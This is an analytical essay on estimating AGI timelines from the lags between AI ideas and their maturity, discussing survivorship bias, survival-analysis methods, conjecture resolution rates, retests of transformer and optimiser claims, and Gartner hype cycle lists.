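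Leaving dead ends off the list does less harm than leaving them out of an average of lags. Years that researchers spent on failed ideas are still years in which few insights appeared, so they lower r. The bigger risk is that some of the listed insights will turn out not to be steps towards AGI, in which case people have found a smaller share of the insights they need than the model assumes. Progress may also not follow a straight line. Epoch AI points out that it will be slower than the line predicts if researchers found the easy insights first, and faster if growing investment speeds up their work.

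The two models give similar probabilities, according to the review:

| Model | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Median Group | 4% | 8% | 15% |

The agreement is not strong confirmation, because both models give a large probability to AGI being extremely hard and neither uses evidence about how capable AI systems are. When Epoch AI's staff divided their confidence among five models, they gave Davidson's 28% but the Median Group's only 3%.

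More recent forecasts mostly don't use the dates of past ideas. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a series of models that estimate how much computing power AGI would need and when it will be available. Later versions also include the effect of AI on AI research. These models also have problems with their inputs. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used an estimate of the brain's computing power to predict AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the original AI Futures Model forecast when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. That forecast used METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete, not the dates of past ideas such as backpropagation.

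## How could AI lags be measured with failures included?

Davidson had no list of the fields that never reached their goals, so he had to guess how far to correct for them. Researchers could draw up such a list for AI ideas, and medical statisticians developed most of the methods for analysing it decades ago.

### A list fixed in the past

The study would start from a document completed on a known date, such as a textbook, a funding programme's list of funded projects, or a conference's list of prize winners. The researcher would take every idea in it, or a random sample, so that an idea's later fame can't affect whether it is included. Gill's study of expert systems started from a 1987 catalogue, and the study of 101 promising medical findings started from old journals. One NeurIPS award goes to papers about ten years old that have turned out to be influential, so a list of its winners would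 contain only successes. Awards made in the year of publication don't have this problem.

A fixed list avoids hindsight but still reflects the prejudices of its time. Patrick Winston's 1977 textbook left out neural networks, so a cohort drawn from it would have missed backpropagation. A random sample of ordinary conference papers would include more unfashionable ideas, but also many that barely count as ideas. The best approach is probably to use two or three sources and check whether they give similar results.

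Next, the researcher writes the dating rules, before looking up what happened to the ideas on the list. An idea might count as mature in the first year that three organisations unconnected with its inventors use it in products. It might count as abandoned after five years in which nobody publishes work on it or sells anything that uses it. The numbers are arbitrary, but two people can apply the rules separately and report how often they disagreed. If the researcher publishes the rules first, nobody can quietly change them after seeing the results.

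When the ideas come from a textbook, measuring each lag from the idea's origin brings back survivorship bias. Suppose a 1977 textbook describes an idea from 1965. That idea has already survived for twelve years, and the book probably omits other ideas from 1965 that researchers had dropped by 1970. To avoid this bias, the researcher can either measure every lag from 1977 or include this idea in the calculation only from age twelve, so that it doesn't affect the estimates for younger ages.

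Finally, the researcher records each idea as matured, pending or abandoned, with the year of any change. If an abandoned idea is revived, the researcher keeps both dates. Some ideas will fit more than one category, as expert systems did when they survived as rules engines. The study should therefore calculate its results under both a strict and a loose definition of maturity, and report the range.

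### Two ways to count an abandoned idea

Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard method for incomplete records in 1958. It can estimate how long patients survive even if some move away before the study ends. A patient who leaves after three years counts as alive for those three years and then drops out of the calculation. Each time a patient dies, the method calculates what share of the patients under observation remain alive. Multiplying these shares together gives an estimate of the share of all patients still alive. For AI ideas, the event is maturing instead of dying, so the result is the share of ideas that have not yet matured.

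The other method, cumulative incidence, is for cases where one event can rule out another. A patient who dies of a heart attack can't later die of cancer, so treating that patient like one who merely moved away would overstate the risk of cancer. This method tracks the share of patients still alive and adds new cancer deaths to the total only from that share.

The ten invented ideas, tracked for 50 years, show the difference.

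| Year | Ideas in progress just before | What happens | Kaplan-Meier: not yet matured | Cumulative incidence: still in progress | Cumulative incidence: matured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 matures | 9/10 = 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 15 | 9 | 4 abandoned | 90% | 90% × 5/9 = 50% | 10% |
| 25 | 5 | 3 abandoned | 90% | 50% × 2/5 = 20% | 10% |
| 30 | 2 | 1 matures | 90% × 1/2 = 45% | 20% × 1/2 = 10% | 10% + 10% = 20% |

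If abandoned ideas count as unfinished, the Kaplan-Meier method estimates a 55% chance that an idea matures by year 30. If they count as permanent failures, the chance is 20%.

The gap comes entirely from the seven abandoned ideas. Only two ideas are left in the calculation at year 30, and one of them matures, so the Kaplan-Meier method in effect treats half of the seven as ideas that would have matured if people had kept working on them. That adds 3.5 imaginary successes to the two real ones, for a total of 5.5 out of ten.

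The 20% figure is the better measure of how often ideas like these mature, because it describes what happened. But abandonment, unlike death, can be reversed. A study that ended in 1975 would have recorded neural networks as a permanent failure. The 55% figure estimates how often ideas would mature if nobody gave up on them, which is closer to what a funder would want to know before promising to support an idea for thirty years. That estimate is probably too high, because people tend to give up on the ideas that look worst, and it depends heavily on the outcomes of just two ideas.

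Most real cases will fall between the two figures. If researchers had revived two of the seven and one of those had matured by year 30, the share would be 30%. The share could also exceed 55%, reaching 90% if people had persisted with all seven and all had worked. A study should report both figures and how many abandoned ideas were revived, so that readers can judge which figure to favour.

When all ten ideas have been followed for fifty years, a plain count of two successes out of ten also gives 20%. Cumulative incidence becomes useful when ideas have different ages. Suppose the study adds ten ideas that are only twelve years old. One matured in year 10 and nine are pending. A plain count now gives three successes out of twenty, or 15%, because it treats the nine pending ideas as failures. Cumulative incidence counts them only up to age twelve, and the estimate for year 30 stays at 20%.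 This assumes that the newer ideas will do as well as the older ones, which is doubtful if the pace of research has changed.

Ten ideas are also far too few to estimate a success rate. Two successes out of ten give a 95% interval of about 3% to 56% for the true rate. Twenty out of a hundred would narrow it to between 13% and 29%.

### How long conjectures stay open

The nearest thing to such a study in a theoretical field covers mathematical conjectures. In 2014, AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians posed and resolved them. It updated the list in 2020. Bergal reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the data closely. On that curve, an open conjecture has a 0.6% chance of being resolved in any given year and about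 16% within thirty years.

AI Impacts used the Kaplan-Meier method to account for the unsolved conjectures. One posed in 1900 and still open in 2020 counts as unsolved for 120 years and then leaves the calculation. The method suits conjectures better than it suits AI ideas, because a conjecture that nobody has worked on for decades remains open, and a proof would still settle it.

The list is less sound than the method. It contains conjectures that people still remembered in 2014, because AI Impacts did not take it from an old source. Bergal points out that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the half-life too short. They may also remember the hardest problems best, which would make it too long. The comparison with AI has another weakness, because a conjecture is a question and an AI idea is a proposed answer. For example, backpropagation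 was a proposed answer to the question of whether anyone could train a network with hidden layers.

The half-life was also estimated before AI began to prove famous conjectures. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 came 167 years after Riemann posed it, but on the old curve 37% of conjectures should last at least that long, so this proof is not surprising. A change in the rate would show up in the number of proofs in a short period. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that on 1 August OpenAI announced ten more mathematical advances by an unreleased model, including solutions to three more of Paul Erdős's problems. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, said that such models were "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

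Calculating a success rate requires counting the problems that stayed open as well as the ones that were solved. The mathematician Terence Tao made a similar point about AI in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), describing "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". He also said that the models were good at searching long lists of problems for easy ones. If so, the success rate could jump while the models solve the easy problems and then fall again.

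The conjectures still open on AI Impacts' 2020 list would make a good test, because AI Impacts listed them before anyone knew which would be resolved. At the old rate, a half-life of 117 years, about 3.5% of them should have been resolved between 2020 and 2026. If 10% were resolved instead, the half-life over those six years would be about 40 years. Adding the new proofs to the old data would hide most of such a change, since the old data cover centuries in which mathematicians worked without AI.

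### Do published improvements survive a retest?

AI researchers have come closer to counting failures in their own field by retesting each other's ideas. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than forty published changes to the transformer in one codebase. They trained each version with about 223 million weights, or the closest match in size or amount of computation, and tested it on language understanding, summarising, answering questions and translation. Most of the changes made no meaningful difference.

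The ideas that helped tended to be small changes, to need more weights or computing time, or to come from the same codebase that the retest used. The last group suggests that some ideas depend on details of their inventors' code.

An inventor whose idea failed could object that it needed different settings. Narang and colleagues checked this for one design, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. They tried 25 configurations. Only two beat their first attempt, and the better one had a loss of 2.265, still worse than the ordinary transformer's 2.182. They also asked the inventors of twelve techniques to check the new versions, and all six who replied said they were correct.

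Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 newer changes and larger models. They first trained models with 1.2 billion weights and scored them on twelve standard tests. To measure how much scores vary by chance, they trained the unmodified model three times, varying only the random starting point and the order of the data.

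At the usual 5% threshold, testing 19 useless changes gives a 62% chance that at least one will look useful. Zhao and colleagues therefore divided the threshold by 19. Two changes passed, but a model with 3 billion weights then failed to train with one of them, HybridNorm, in all three attempts. The only change left was Softpick, which makes the transformer ignore words whose attention scores are below average.

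One success in 19 is about 5%, but this strict count may be too low. Seven candidates, including Softpick, finished training at the larger size, and all seven beat the unmodified model by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. There was only one run of the larger unmodified model, and if its score was low by chance, all seven would look better than they are. But the score would have to be unusually low to explain these gains, since the scores of identical models at the smaller size typically varied by only 0.2 points. The number of useful changes among the 19 could well be closer to seven than to one.

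The rate would be lower among all the changes that researchers try. Zhao and colleagues included only changes with a published evaluation in a model of at least half a billion weights, and nearly all of these came with a claim of improvement. This count, too, leaves out ideas that someone tried for an afternoon and dropped.

### Faster training, or a slow comparison?

Claims about optimisers are easier to check because they usually specify a speedup. An optimiser is the rule that uses gradients to update a model's weights, and for years the standard one for language models has been AdamW, a variant of Adam. Inventors of rival optimisers have often claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW does.

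*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten rival optimisers with AdamW, adjusting the settings of each one separately. It measured speed by the amount of text needed to reach a given loss, so an optimiser that needs 10 billion word pieces where AdamW needs 14 billion has a speed-up of 1.4. No rival exceeded that figure. The best were about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in the smallest models, with 130 million weights, but only about 1.1 times as fast in models with 1.2 billion.

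Much of the claimed advantage came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied set-up, changing only the size of the training steps made AdamW up to twice as fast. Comparing optimisers before training ended could also mislead, because their ranking sometimes changed later in training.

From these results, Wen and colleagues predicted that Muon, one of the best rivals to AdamW, would do slightly worse than AdamW in a model with 7 billion weights, though they did not train one. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) takes the opposite view of this family of optimisers.

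A second retest from the same month ranked the rivals differently. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found that two optimisers, AdEMAMix and Mars, did better than Muon. Wen and colleagues think this is mainly because Semenov's group processed less text per weight update, which favours methods that average out noise. But according to *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026), Semenov and colleagues saw the same two methods do particularly well with large amounts of text per update, so that explanation may be wrong. Two careful groups would therefore have put different optimisers on a list of successes.

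Muon also shows why a retest can't replace a study of lags. Its inventors released it in 2024, and the Chinese company Moonshot used a variant of it in 2025 to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights. If maturity means use in a leading model, Muon took about a year to mature, even if its advantage at that size was small.

A retest measures whether an idea works with current models and computers, not whether it will work later. If someone had retested neural networks in 2000, support vector machines would probably have won on many tasks. That result would have been correct, but a poor guide to how neural networks would perform in 2012. Zhao and colleagues accept that some of the ideas that failed in their tests might help in much larger models. They also built only part of one failed design, HyperConnections, because the rest did not fit their shared code. To turn a retest into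 a study of lags, someone would have to keep a list of the failed ideas and retest them every few years.

Some of the early winners have lasted. Two of the changes that helped in 2021 were SwiGLU, which replaces a simple function inside each layer with a product of two, and RMSNorm, which keeps the numbers in a network from growing too large and uses less computation than the method it replaces. Both had become standard five years later, so they were part of the unmodified model that Zhao and colleagues used for comparison. This is mild evidence that passing a retest predicts later use, although both were already becoming more common for other reasons.

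### Counting the technologies on the hype lists

The consulting firm Gartner has published a list of emerging technologies every year since 1995, placing each one along a curve called the hype cycle. The curve rises to a peak of excitement, falls into disappointment and then climbs gradually to practical use. Old lists are attractive for a cohort study because Gartner's analysts chose the entries before anyone knew how they would turn out.

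The investor Michael Mullany counted more than 200 technologies on the hype cycle lists from 2000 to 2016, in an article reprinted as Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Over 50 appeared in only one year. Of those that stayed for several years, about a fifth became obsolete before reaching mainstream use. Only a handful, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, went from early excitement to maturity roughly as the curve predicts. In a passage quoted in Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*, Mullany concludes that the median technology doesn't follow the cycle and that people think it does because they remember the past selectively.

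The Economist estimated in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into disappointment never recover.

Neither count gives the share that reached wide use, since a technology can become common without any disappointment on the way. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) gives a much higher figure, citing a study of 151 technologies as showing that most pass through all the stages to wide acceptance. That study, by Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen in *Picking the ICT technology winners*, covers Gartner's lists from 2008 to 2017, and they describe it as a set of indices calculated from those lists. A technology's position on a list is Gartner's opinion of its progress, so such indices would be weak evidence of how many people used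 it.

Leaving the list doesn't necessarily mean that a technology failed, either. Gartner (2019) dropped most of the previous year's entries to make room for new ones, but said this did not mean they were no longer important. Gartner (2024) removed "operational AI systems" from its separate AI list because another entry, "AI engineering", had absorbed it. Someone who counted every dropped entry as an abandoned technology would count all of these as failures.

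The lists also start late in the life of an idea. They include a technology only after it has attracted attention from businesses, so they omit ideas that never left the laboratory, and every lag measured from them leaves out the years of research before the first listing. This probably explains why Gartner says innovations often take three to five years to move through the cycle, while Brooks allows ten to twenty years for research alone.

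Even so, the old lists include forecasts, which a textbook lacks. Gartner sorts the entries by how long it expects them to take to reach mainstream use, in bands from under two years to more than ten. A researcher could check each forecast against what happened, including for technologies that failed. The first list, from 1995, contains at least one large error, since Gartner placed speech recognition close to maturity and it took decades longer.
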